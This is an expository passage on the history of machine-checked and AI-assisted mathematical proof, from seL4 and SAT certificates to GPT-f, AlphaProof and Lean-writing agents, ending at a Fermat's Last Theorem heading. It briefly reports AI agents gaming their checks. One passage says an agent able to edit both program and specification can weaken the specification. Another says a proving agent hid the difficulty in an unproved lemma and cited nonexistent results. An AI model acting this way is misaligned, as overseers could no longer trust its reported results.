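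Fetzer was right that no proof covers the hardware, but this is a weak reason not to verify software. The seL4 proof replaces a general worry about 8,700 lines of C with a short list of assumptions that people can test or remove one by one, as the team did with the compiler. His objection also applies to computer-checked mathematics, but it matters less there because a proof checker depends on the hardware only during one run, which anyone can repeat on another machine, while a verified program depends on it every time someone uses the program.

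### What AI agents have changed

In 2025 a researcher at the verification company Galois asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to formalize in Lean a 2009 paper he had co-written on proving properties of concurrent programs. He had the agent write a plan and carry it out in stages, stating each theorem first and proving it later. He wrote almost no Lean himself. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed about half the plan in 2,535 lines, and that he could probably have done the work much faster by hand.

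He blamed rare misunderstandings that produced no error message. The agent would write a misunderstanding into the comments and later rely on it, and he needed his own expertise to notice this. He trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them. But more than 60% of the code was definitions, and he would have had to audit all of them to be certain the theorems meant what he intended.

Agents were much more useful a year later. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers described how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs with unsafe references to memory. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey still had to supply new strategies for some of the harder steps. They produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with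 an estimated five to six months without AI. Their rate was more than 1,400 lines a day, compared with about 45 per person per day for the seL4 team. The lines are not directly comparable, so the estimated four- to fivefold speedup is probably a better guide.

Other changes owe less to AI. The seL4 programmers had to avoid several common features of C to make their code easier to verify. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptography library in Rust, and a tool named Aeneas translates the engineers' ordinary code into Lean. Son Ho, who works on the project, says in the talk that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it". Lean's developers have also sped up the step that turns a program and its specification into claims to prove, which used to slow down sharply as programs grew. One verifier had been about three times slower than Dafny, an established verification language. After they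 rebuilt it on the new system, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmark programs.

In another case, an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean without human help. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI proved, roughly, that compressing any data with it and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

This is a good property for a compression program to have, and it is quick to understand. But a program that left the data unchanged would have it too. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when the decompressor receives a damaged or malicious file. Lean can check the proof, but a person has to notice what the theorem leaves out.

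The seL4 team wrote its abstract specification in about four person-months, while the proof took 20 person-years. If agents take over the proof, most of the work left for people will be writing and checking the specification. That work may also become harder. While proving that the abstract and executable specifications matched, the team made about 500 changes to them, and about half of these related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. They found the problems because they were doing the proof themselves. When an agent gets stuck, someone still has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong, and an agent allowed to edit both can make the proof easier by weakening the specification.

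Signal Shot will test this on a much larger scale. In April 2026 the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced that they would use Lean and AI to verify Signal's encryption protocol and the Rust code that implements it. More than 100 million people rely on Signal, according to de Moura (2026, *Lean*). Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation divide the work into stages, which include verifying the protocols as abstract designs, verifying individual functions in the code, and later connecting the two, much as the seL4 team connected its specifications to the C program. For the protocols, people also have to define what an attacker can do, including which messages the attacker can read or change and which secret keys the attacker might steal. If people leave out something that real attackers can do, messages may still be exposed even if every proof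 is correct.

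## Large-scale proof without language models: the Pythagorean triples problem and the Equational Theories Project

In 2016 a computer solved the Pythagorean triples problem, a question about whole numbers, with a proof that would fill more than 60 billion printed pages, compared with 3,500 for the seL4 proof. It did so without a language model. Language models also played only a small role in the Equational Theories Project, in which volunteers settled 22 million questions in algebra between 2024 and 2025. These two cases therefore separate the effects of scale from the effects of language models.

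### SAT solving by hand

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. Questions about finite arrangements can often be written as such formulas. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Can we colour each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no equation a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour? The numbers a and b may be equal.

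Each number has a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each equation becomes two clauses. For 1 + 4 = 5, one clause requires at least one of 1, 4 and 5 to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue.

1. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
2. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
3. Since 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 and 4 are both red, 3 must be blue.
4. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the number 5 must be blue.
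5. But 2 + 3 = 5, and 2, 3 and 5 are now all blue.

If 1 is blue, the same steps with the colours swapped lead to the same contradiction, so no colouring works. For the numbers 1 to 4, the first three steps give a valid colouring.

Every step here applies Davis and Putnam's rule for clauses with only one alternative left. In harder problems, these forced steps run out and the solver has to guess. When a guess leads to a contradiction, a modern solver works out which choices caused it and records a new clause that rules them out. In our example, it would record "1 is blue", and the forced steps would then reach the second contradiction without a guess.

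If the answer is yes, the solver can print the colouring and anyone can check it. A negative answer is harder to trust because solvers are complicated programs. In *Brute trust*, Heule recalls a colleague who had tested one of the field's most reliable solvers on a million small problems and considered one of its techniques "experimentally correct". Heule and others still worried about the technique.

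Solvers therefore write a proof certificate, which is essentially the list of clauses they recorded. For the numbers 1 to 5 it has two lines, "1 is blue" and "contradiction". To check a line, a program assumes the line is false and follows the forced steps until it reaches a contradiction. The checker never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. Real certificates also allow steps that remove some solutions, as long as at least one would remain if any existed. For example, such a step could fix 1 as red, since swapping the colours in a solution gives another solution.

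### A million pieces

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether every colouring of the whole numbers with finitely many colours contains a triple whose numbers all have the same colour. Graham offered $100 for the answer with two colours. By 2015 the best known two-colouring without such a triple reached 7,664. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that such a colouring exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

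The number of ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825 has 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all. The team wrote the problem as a formula, with one variable per number and two clauses per triple, and then shrank it. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can choose its colour last to make that triple mixed, so we can drop the triple. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers and 14,672 clauses. The team also fixed the colour of 2,520, which belongs to the most triples.

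They solved the rest with a method named cube-and-conquer:

1. A program tries both colours for a number, follows the forced steps, and measures how much each choice tightens the problem. It splits the problem on a number for which both colours tighten it a lot, and then does the same in each half.
2. It stops splitting a part when about 3,000 of its clauses have only two alternatives left. This gave exactly a million parts, each defined by between 12 and 49 choices of colour.
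3. The program splits each part again in a similar way, which makes billions of pieces in total.
4. An ordinary clause-recording solver settles the pieces one after another, and reuses what it recorded in one piece for later pieces of the same part.

Splitting is good at choices that affect the whole problem, and clause recording is good at finding short contradictions once a problem is heavily constrained. On this problem, combining them was about twice as fast as splitting alone and often far faster than clause recording alone.

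With the standard rule for choosing where to split, the job would have taken an estimated 300,000 processor-hours. Tuning the rule by hand cut this to about 35,000 (21,900 for splitting and 13,200 for solving), or two days on 800 processor cores. McCune had chosen settings for his Robbins searches in much the same way. In both cases people guided the search but didn't supply any step of the argument.

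### Checking 200 terabytes

The certificate takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression. The team published a 68-gigabyte file that records only the splits. Anyone can use this file to regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in about 16,000. The proof also shows separately that the million parts cover every possible colouring.

The program that first checked the certificate had not been proved correct. Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described a checker that its developers had proved correct. They regenerated the proof in 508 processor-days and translated it into a more detailed format that lists the earlier clauses to use at each line. In our example, it would list the five equations in order. The detailed version took up 389 terabytes, and checking it took 2,608 processor-days. The checker verified all million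 parts and confirmed that together they cover every case. It couldn't handle the step that had simplified the formula, but *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) reports a check of that step too. A reader still has to trust that the formula expresses the problem, but the program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long.

Heule then used cube-and-conquer on the five-colour version of our hand example. The fifth Schur number is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without a single-colour a + b = c. The largest n is 4 with two colours, 13 with three and 44 with four, and Heule proved that it is 160 with five. The search took 14 processor-years and produced a two-petabyte certificate, about ten times as large as the Pythagorean one when both use the same format. Another verified checker accepted it after about 36 processor-years of conversion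 and checking.

Verified checkers used to be slower than unverified ones, but *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) presents one, built by AI agents, that runs as fast as a good unverified checker, at least on certificates of a few gigabytes.

### Why 7,825?

Heule and colleagues wrote that, to a person, proofs like theirs are "a giant heap of random information". They did extract one explanation. Once 2,520 has its colour, 2,304 other numbers or so have the same colour in every valid colouring of 1 to 7,824. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. But

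5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 can have neither colour. The number 5 fails in the hand example for the same reason, because 1 and 4 are red while 2 and 3 are blue. There we could also see why those four numbers had their colours. Here only the computation shows it. The blog post *how hard really is sat* (2016) lists all seven triples that contain 7,825 and finds nothing that marks it out as a barrier.

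The proof of the four colour theorem includes a readable argument that reduces all maps to a finite list of cases. The readable part of the Pythagorean proof shows little more than that the program covered every case. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule wrote that the size was not important and that a shorter proof would have been preferable. Some sceptics doubted that the proof means anything, and *The science of brute force* answers them in its abstract by citing uses in safety and verification. This defends the method better than the proof, because engineers can use the same solvers and certificates to check a chip, but nobody has needed the 200 terabytes to prove another theorem.

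The team asked whether a human-readable proof exists, or whether an enormous list of cases is the best anyone can do. Ten years later a language model, ChatGPT Astra, answered this for two colours by finding an argument that Leng (2026) rewrote in more detail in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*.

The proof gives every number the colour +1 or −1. If three numbers don't all have the same colour, multiplying their colours in pairs gives +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. So if no triple had a single colour, this sum would be −1 for every triple, and its average over any family of triples would be −1. The proof picks families for which earlier theorems determine the limit of each product's average. None of the three limits is negative, so they can't add up to −1.

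Unlike the computation, this proof explains why any two-colouring of the positive integers must contain a single-colour triple. But it uses limits and gives no bound, so only the computation shows that the threshold is 7,825. The model had first spent ten hours on the general question without settling it, and the problem is still open for three or more colours. *Pythagorean triples in level sets of completely multiplicative functions* (2026) notes that, for any number of colours, there is always a triple in which the two smaller numbers have the same colour.

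### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

McCune's program EQP had settled one question about which algebraic laws follow from others. In September 2024 Terence Tao launched a project to settle 22 million such questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people, including some without graduate training in mathematics, finished it in seven months.

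An operation, such as addition, combines two elements x and y into one, written x ◇ y. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project aimed to determine, for every pair of the 4,694 laws in which ◇ appears at most four times, whether every operation that obeys one law must also obey the other.

Some implications between laws are easy to settle. The law x ◇ x = y ◇ z implies x ◇ y = z ◇ w, because it makes every product equal to x ◇ x. One counterexample is enough to show that one law doesn't imply another. For example, the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x doesn't imply the associative law (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). Let 1 ◇ 1 = 0 and let every other product of 0s and 1s be 1. This operation is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 is 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) is 1.

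| Answer | Number of pairs | Share | What settled them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 8,178,279 | 37.1% | Mostly automated provers, plus simple rules for combining their results |
| No | 13,632,566 | 61.9% | A search of all operations on two to four elements |
| No | 222,791 | 1.0% | Larger or infinite examples, and other arguments |

(The totals include the 4,694 trivial cases in which a law implies itself.)

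Only 10,657 of the true implications needed their own proof. The others followed from these, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and because reversing every product in both laws turns one true implication into another. People proved a few of the 10,657 by hand, and provers such as Vampire did the rest. Volunteers wrote programs that translated the provers' output into Lean, so nobody had to trust the provers.

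One counterexample can also settle many questions at once. An operation that obeys 500 of the laws and breaks the other 4,194 refutes about two million implications. The search through all 4.3 billion operations on two to four elements took 165 processor-hours, and 524 of those operations were enough to refute 98% of the false implications.

### The last one per cent

There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations on five elements, too many to search, so the volunteers looked for counterexamples with a particular form. For instance, one operation on the numbers 0 to 10 defines x ◇ y as the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. It obeys x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) but not x = x ◇ x, since 1 ◇ 1 is 8. A computer can quickly try many such formulas.

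At least 820 other implications fail only on infinite sets, so no finite table can refute them. For many difficult cases, volunteers built an infinite table one entry at a time. To show that x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)) does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x, they started with 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2 and 1 ◇ 0 = 3. These entries break the second law, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) is 2 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 is 3. The volunteers then filled each empty entry with a new number, along with any other entries that the first law forced.

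The first law would later force two values into one entry if x ◇ y and z ◇ y were equal for different x and z. They therefore added a rule against this and showed that the table could always grow without breaking it. People often missed cases in arguments like this, and provers and Lean exposed important gaps.

A different idea was to distort an operation that obeyed both laws until it broke one of them. Take strings of five bits arranged in a circle. To find a bit of x ◇ y, look at the next bit of x and the previous bit of y, and write 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. This operation obeys

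x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)).

On the right-hand side, the shifts cancel for x. The variable y appears twice, shifted two places forward and three places back, which is the same position in a circle of five. But the operation breaks x = (x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x), because if x is 10000, then x ◇ x is 11111, and 11111 ◇ 11111 is 00000. Without the shifts, the operation would obey both laws.

About two dozen of the negative answers each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest task was showing that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). The proof took several months and combined many methods, and several people wrote its more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

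Language models contributed little. They helped write code for the project's websites, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about what one law implies. On difficult cases, they rarely suggested anything the participants hadn't already thought of. Tao describes the automated provers, which did much of the work, as "good old fashioned AI" in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*.

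### What the whole table taught

The 4,694 laws fall into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws. The largest group has 1,496 laws, nearly a third of the total, each of which forces all elements to be equal. Every other law holds in some structure with two to five elements, except for one law and its mirror image, which need seven.

The answers also follow patterns that nobody has fully described. A small neural network trained on 0.5% of them predicted the rest with 98.9% accuracy. Bolan and colleagues doubt that the network merely learned to chain implications, because it trained on a random sample smaller than the set of answers from which the rest can be deduced.

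The project also led to new mathematical questions. Finite operations that obey the five-bit law above always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, but nobody has proved this. One question about finite sets is still open, namely whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. More than once, participants thought they had proved that it does, but they had left out a "for all" when they typed the problem into a prover, so the prover had correctly proved a different statement.

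Lean let strangers work together without checking each other's proofs, but organisers still had to review the definitions and divide up the work. Lean checked only the 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones from which the others follow, and ordinary programs filled in the rest. Other researchers have used the project's implications to test Vampire, in experiments cited by *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on certified proofs about equations.

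The Pythagorean computation settled one question and produced methods and a few facts about 7,825. The Equational Theories Project produced a table and also new constructions and conjectures, most of which came from the roughly one per cent of questions that routine searches couldn't settle. Its participants suspect that they missed some ideas by using automated provers so early, because some implications may have had more interesting proofs that people could read. They also developed a substantial theory of the law x = x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ (x ◇ z)) to answer questions that finite counterexamples later settled. They write that they would not have found the theory if they had found those counterexamples first.

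## AlphaProof and provers that learn from a checker

Provers such as Vampire proved thousands of implications for the Equational Theories Project and were no better at the last one than at the first. A resolution prover improves only when people rewrite or retune it. Since about 2020, researchers have also built provers that improve with practice. These repeat four steps:

1. Propose. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, reads the current goal and suggests several tactics.
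2. Check. The proof assistant runs each tactic. It rejects those that don't apply and returns the new goals that the others leave.
3. Search. The program now has a branching tree of goals. It picks one to work on next and continues until it has a complete proof or runs out of time.
4. Learn. A finished proof is a list of goals, each with a tactic that worked. Training adjusts the network's numbers so that it suggests those tactics more readily for similar goals.

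Without step 2, the network would also learn from its own mistakes.

### GPT-f

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-f, one of the first such provers to use a language model. GPT-f works in Metamath, a proof assistant in which the user makes every step by naming an earlier theorem and saying what to substitute for its variables. Metamath's main library had about 38,000 proofs, which gave the network some three million steps to learn from.

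Their example is a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. A natural first step is to apply the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching its conclusion with the goal shows that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but leaves B undetermined. The right choice is 4 + 1, because 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 is easier to prove and 4 + 1 = 5 is the definition of 5. A resolution prover would leave B open until a later match filled it in. GPT-f generates a value, just as the Lean user in the proof about even squares had to propose k × n. Polu and Sutskever suspected that older provers were weak largely because they couldn't invent expressions like this.

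For each goal, GPT-f samples 32 possible next steps. At first it chose which goal to work on by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that led there. This favoured shallow goals, since ten steps with a probability of one half each give a score of 1/1,024. Polu and Sutskever then trained the network to estimate the chance that a goal can be proved, using goals from its own past searches, each marked as proved or not. If a step leaves two goals with estimates of 90% and 50%, the step scores 45%, because the proof needs both.

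The best version proved 56% of about 1,000 theorems it had not seen in training, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. It also found 23 proofs shorter than those in the Metamath library, whose maintainers adopted them.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof works in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as combining a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

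AlphaZero has a more careful way of choosing where to search. Each option gets the score

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of trying the option so far, P is the probability the network first gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has tried all the options together, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. A favourite with P = 0.6 that the search has tried 80 times with an average of 0.3 scores about 0.37. An option with P = 0.1 and the same average, but only four tries, scores 0.5, so the search tries it next. The network's opinion matters most at the start, and results gradually replace it.

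A chess program can generate endless practice games by playing itself, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people had written few in Lean. DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced multiple translations of each problem, for a total of 80 million formal statements according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, and learned from its successes.

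Nobody could have checked all 80 million translations for faithfulness. An unfaithful translation would ruin a claim to have proved the original theorem, but it hardly matters for practice. If the translator drops a condition and makes a theorem false, as in the Fermat example with zeros, the network can still learn from the disproof, which is itself a correct proof.

AlphaProof also trained during the contest. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated variations, proved those it could, learned from the proofs and tried again. A variation might restrict the problem to even numbers or to numbers below some limit.

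### The 2024 Olympiad, problem by problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives top school students six problems, worth seven points each. In 2024, people translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof attempted the algebra, number theory and combinatorics problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the geometry.

| Problem | Task | Solved by | Time |
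| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, algebra | Find every real α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n (⌊x⌋ is x rounded down) | AlphaProof | up to three days |
| 2, number theory | Find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n | AlphaProof | up to three days |
| 3, combinatorics | After some point, each term of a sequence counts how often the previous term has appeared; prove that every second term eventually follows a repeating pattern | nobody's program | |
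| 4, geometry | Prove that two angles in a figure add up to 180° | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5, combinatorics | Find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with 2,022 hidden monsters | nobody's program | |
| 6, algebra | For functions that obey a certain rule, find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r) | AlphaProof | up to three days |

DeepMind didn't publish separate times for problems 1, 2 and 6. The contestants had four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

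Three of the solved problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The answer to problem 1 is the even integers. If α is even, the sum is αn(n + 1)/2, which is n times the integer (α/2)(n + 1). If α is odd, the condition fails at n = 2, because α + 2α is odd. Most of the proof consists of ruling out fractions and irrational numbers.

AlphaProof started from a Lean version of problem 6 with the answer left blank and had to fill it in, as DeepMind's Eric Wieser explained in the discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). The post *AI achieves silver medal standard* pointed out that the published version contains the answer, 2.

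The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions, which scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold and only five solved problem 6.

Lean's users admired the proofs but found them very ugly. Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof for problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The first case contains the entire substantive argument, and the second is trivial. Lean accepts a correct proof even if it includes pointless steps. Kim Morrison thought the strange style suggested that the system had learned more by "self play against Lean" than by reading human proofs, and worried that people and future AI systems might not understand each other's mathematics.

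Kevin Buzzard thought AI was still far from doing research mathematics, because Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques. He also saw that no test would satisfy him. If the theorem was already known, the program might have seen its proof, and if it was a new contest problem, the program had seen the techniques. He said he could ask it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but "everyone knows this is ridiculous", though an AI proved the hypothesis 28 months later.

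### From the Olympiad to research questions

At the 2025 IMO, Google and OpenAI used general language models that wrote ordinary proofs, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. Harmonic reached the same standard with Aristotle, a system that proves theorems in Lean. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that only one of that year's problems was hard, and it was among the three hardest since 2000. The results therefore placed the systems' ability only within a very wide range.

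Two Lean provers, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems on that year's Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, and a third, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Numina-Lean-Agent is a general programming agent with access to Lean, and its makers did not train it specifically to prove theorems.

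At the 2026 Olympiad, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 contestants achieved. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) that companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and that the organisers marked the programs' answers. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to four other models and said that all of them scored the full 42 points.

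The Olympiad could no longer separate the best systems, and it had never tested research. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians addressed the first half of Buzzard's complaint with *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. They had answered the questions but never made the answers public, and they kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February, so no model could have read them. Anyone could try the questions for a week. Google reported that its research agent Aletheia solved six of the ten, according to most of the experts it asked, though the experts disagreed about one of the six.

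The organisers treated that round as an informal experiment. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they tested and graded four systems themselves between March and June. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and university teams built the other three, which call publicly available models.

Grading ordinary proofs takes a lot of expert time. Google DeepMind had earlier run Aletheia on hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 13 (6.5%) of 200 reviewed proposed solutions were "meaningfully correct". The paper therefore requires a complete Lean proof. This would remove the wrong proofs, but a proof that answers an unintended reading of the problem would still pass.

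### An agent and a compiler

The common design in 2026 is an AI agent that drafts a proof, compiles it in Lean, reads the error messages and repairs the draft. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, give a clear account of one such system, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. Its basic version works like this:

1. A person supplies a Lean file with the theorem and the word `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean lets `sorry` stand in for any missing proof, so the file compiles with gaps in it. Markers show which parts the agent may edit.
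2. A language model thinks about the problem and edits the file. It can add lemmas of its own and leave `sorry` in their proofs for the time being.
3. Lean compiles the file, and any error message goes back to the model for its next edit.
4. If gaps remain when the session ends, the model adds a comment on what it learned, and the next session starts from that file.
5. When no `sorry` is left, another program checks that the proof compiles and that the agent hasn't changed the theorem.

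The full version can also send a gap in a proof to AlphaProof, which proves it, disproves it or fails. It keeps a shared pool of unfinished drafts. Lean can't rank these drafts because it only accepts or rejects them, so a cheaper language model compares them and rates them the way chess players are rated.

One of the Erdős problems it solved concerns two sets. The first contains every sum of different powers of 3, such as 9 + 1 = 10, and the second every sum of different powers of 4. The question is whether the numbers formed by adding a member of the first set to a member of the second always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. Up to N, there are roughly N^0.63 numbers in the first set and N^0.5 in the second. That gives roughly N^1.13 pairs, more than enough to cover every whole number up to N, but counting doesn't settle the question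 because different pairs can have the same sum.

The answer is no, because powers of 3 and 4 sometimes nearly coincide. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in the first set below 243 is 81 + 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 121, and the largest in the second set below 256 is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. A sum that doesn't use 243 or anything bigger is therefore at most 121 + 85 = 206, so no sum lies in the range from 207 to 242. The agent's proof uses such near-coincidences repeatedly, at larger and larger scales, to show that the sums thin out.

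In a published run, the agent guessed the right answer and wrote a draft with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three in ten minutes and failed on the fourth, which contained nearly all the difficulty. The agent then split that lemma into three: that the powers come close enough together, that this leaves gaps, and that the gaps give the result. AlphaProof proved all three in under three minutes.

The full system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, two of which had been open for 56 years, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. An AI had translated these into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each definition gave the correct first few terms. The basic version, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, later solved the same nine Erdős problems, although it cost more on the harder ones. That comparison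 covers only problems the full version had already solved, so we can't tell how the two compare on the other 344.

When the agent failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other drafts it relied on "known results" that did not exist. A referee might miss either flaw in an ordinary proof, but in Lean both leave a `sorry` in the file.

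People still had to check that the formal statements matched the intended problems. The first formal version of the problem about powers of 3 and 4 used a different notion of density than intended, and the team noticed only after the agent had proved it. The agent then solved the corrected version. It also solved a real-number version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green before Green explained that he had meant complex numbers.

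### Is this still the scheme of 1956?

In outline, GPT-f and AlphaProof search for proofs the way the Logic Theorist did in 1956. GPT-f matches a goal with the conclusion of an earlier theorem, which gives it smaller goals to prove. Like the Logic Theorist, it searches a tree of goals and stops when every branch it needs ends in something already established. AlphaProof does the same, using Lean's tactics as the steps and Lean's kernel to check the final proof.

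But the outline also fits an impractical program that lists every string of symbols and checks whether any of them is a proof. The important difference is how many candidates a program must try. If a proof has 20 steps and 32 tactics look plausible at each one, there are 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences to try. If a network can narrow the choice to two tactics at each step, about a million remain. The Logic Theorist's designers had to write rules by hand to narrow the search, whereas GPT-f and AlphaProof learned to narrow it from millions of examples.

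These programs also propose things that matching the goal would not produce, such as the 4 + 1 in GPT-f's example, the even numbers in problem 1, and the three lemmas about powers of 3 and 4. A person working with EQP or Sledgehammer had to supply steps like these. The agents depart further from the old scheme, because they write a plan in ordinary language and reorganise the whole proof when part of it fails.

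The supply of practice problems is also new. Wang's second program generated theorems too, but it could only print them. AlphaProof became better at proving theorems by practicing on its 80 million statements and its variations on contest problems.

Finally, extra computing buys more than it used to. GPT-f's success rate depended on how many times it attempted each theorem:

| Attempts per theorem | Theorems proved |
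| --- | --- |
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 47.3% |
| 8 | 51.3% |
| 16 | 54.1% |
| 32 | 56.5% |

Going from two attempts per theorem to eight raised GPT-f's success rate by about eight percentage points, whereas Sledgehammer gained two points when given four times as long. The two tests used different theorems, so the comparison is rough. Each doubling of GPT-f's attempts added less than the one before because some theorems were almost out of its reach, and repetition helps little with those. With about a 24% chance of proving each theorem on every attempt, it would have proved nearly all of them in 32 attempts.

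Training on general text and mathematics before any Metamath raised GPT-f's score from 32% to 43%, and two rounds of learning from its own searches raised it to 47%. Each round took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Doubling the network's size added nothing, perhaps because the Metamath library was too small for it to learn more.

Later progress is harder to attribute to computing alone. On miniF2F, a standard set of contest problems written in formal language, the best results rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which solved 243 of 244 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the source of these figures, warns against reading them as a single curve. The 2021 system made eight attempts at each problem, while a 2024 system that reached 63.5% generated about 200,000 candidates for each. Models, training data and Lean's library also changed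 over those years.

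## Fermat's Last Theorem, formalized by people and by AI agents

Contest problems need little background, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up 129 pages and relies on thousands more, most of which nobody had formalized. In October 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalize a proof of the theorem in Lean. In August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days.

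### The argument

Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for those. Suppose that p is a prime and that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey used such numbers to write down a curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Kenneth Ribet proved that this curve can't be modular, but Wiles, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, proved that it must be. So there is no such curve, and no such a, b and c.

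A simpler curve, y² + y = x³ − x², shows what "modular" means. Choose a prime, and count the pairs of remainders x and y for which the two sides leave the same remainder on division by that prime. There are 4 pairs for the prime 2, 4 for 3, 4 for 5 and 9 for 7. Subtracting each count from its prime gives −2, −1, 1 and −2. Now multiply out

q × (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)²… × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)²…

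The result begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷, and the coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are the same four numbers. The match continues for every larger prime except 11, which the definition leaves out. The product is a modular form, a highly symmetric function, and 11 is its level. A curve is modular if its counts match the coefficients of some modular form in this way.

Ribet showed that if Frey's curve were modular, there would be a modular form of the same kind with level 2, but no such form exists.

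### Two projects

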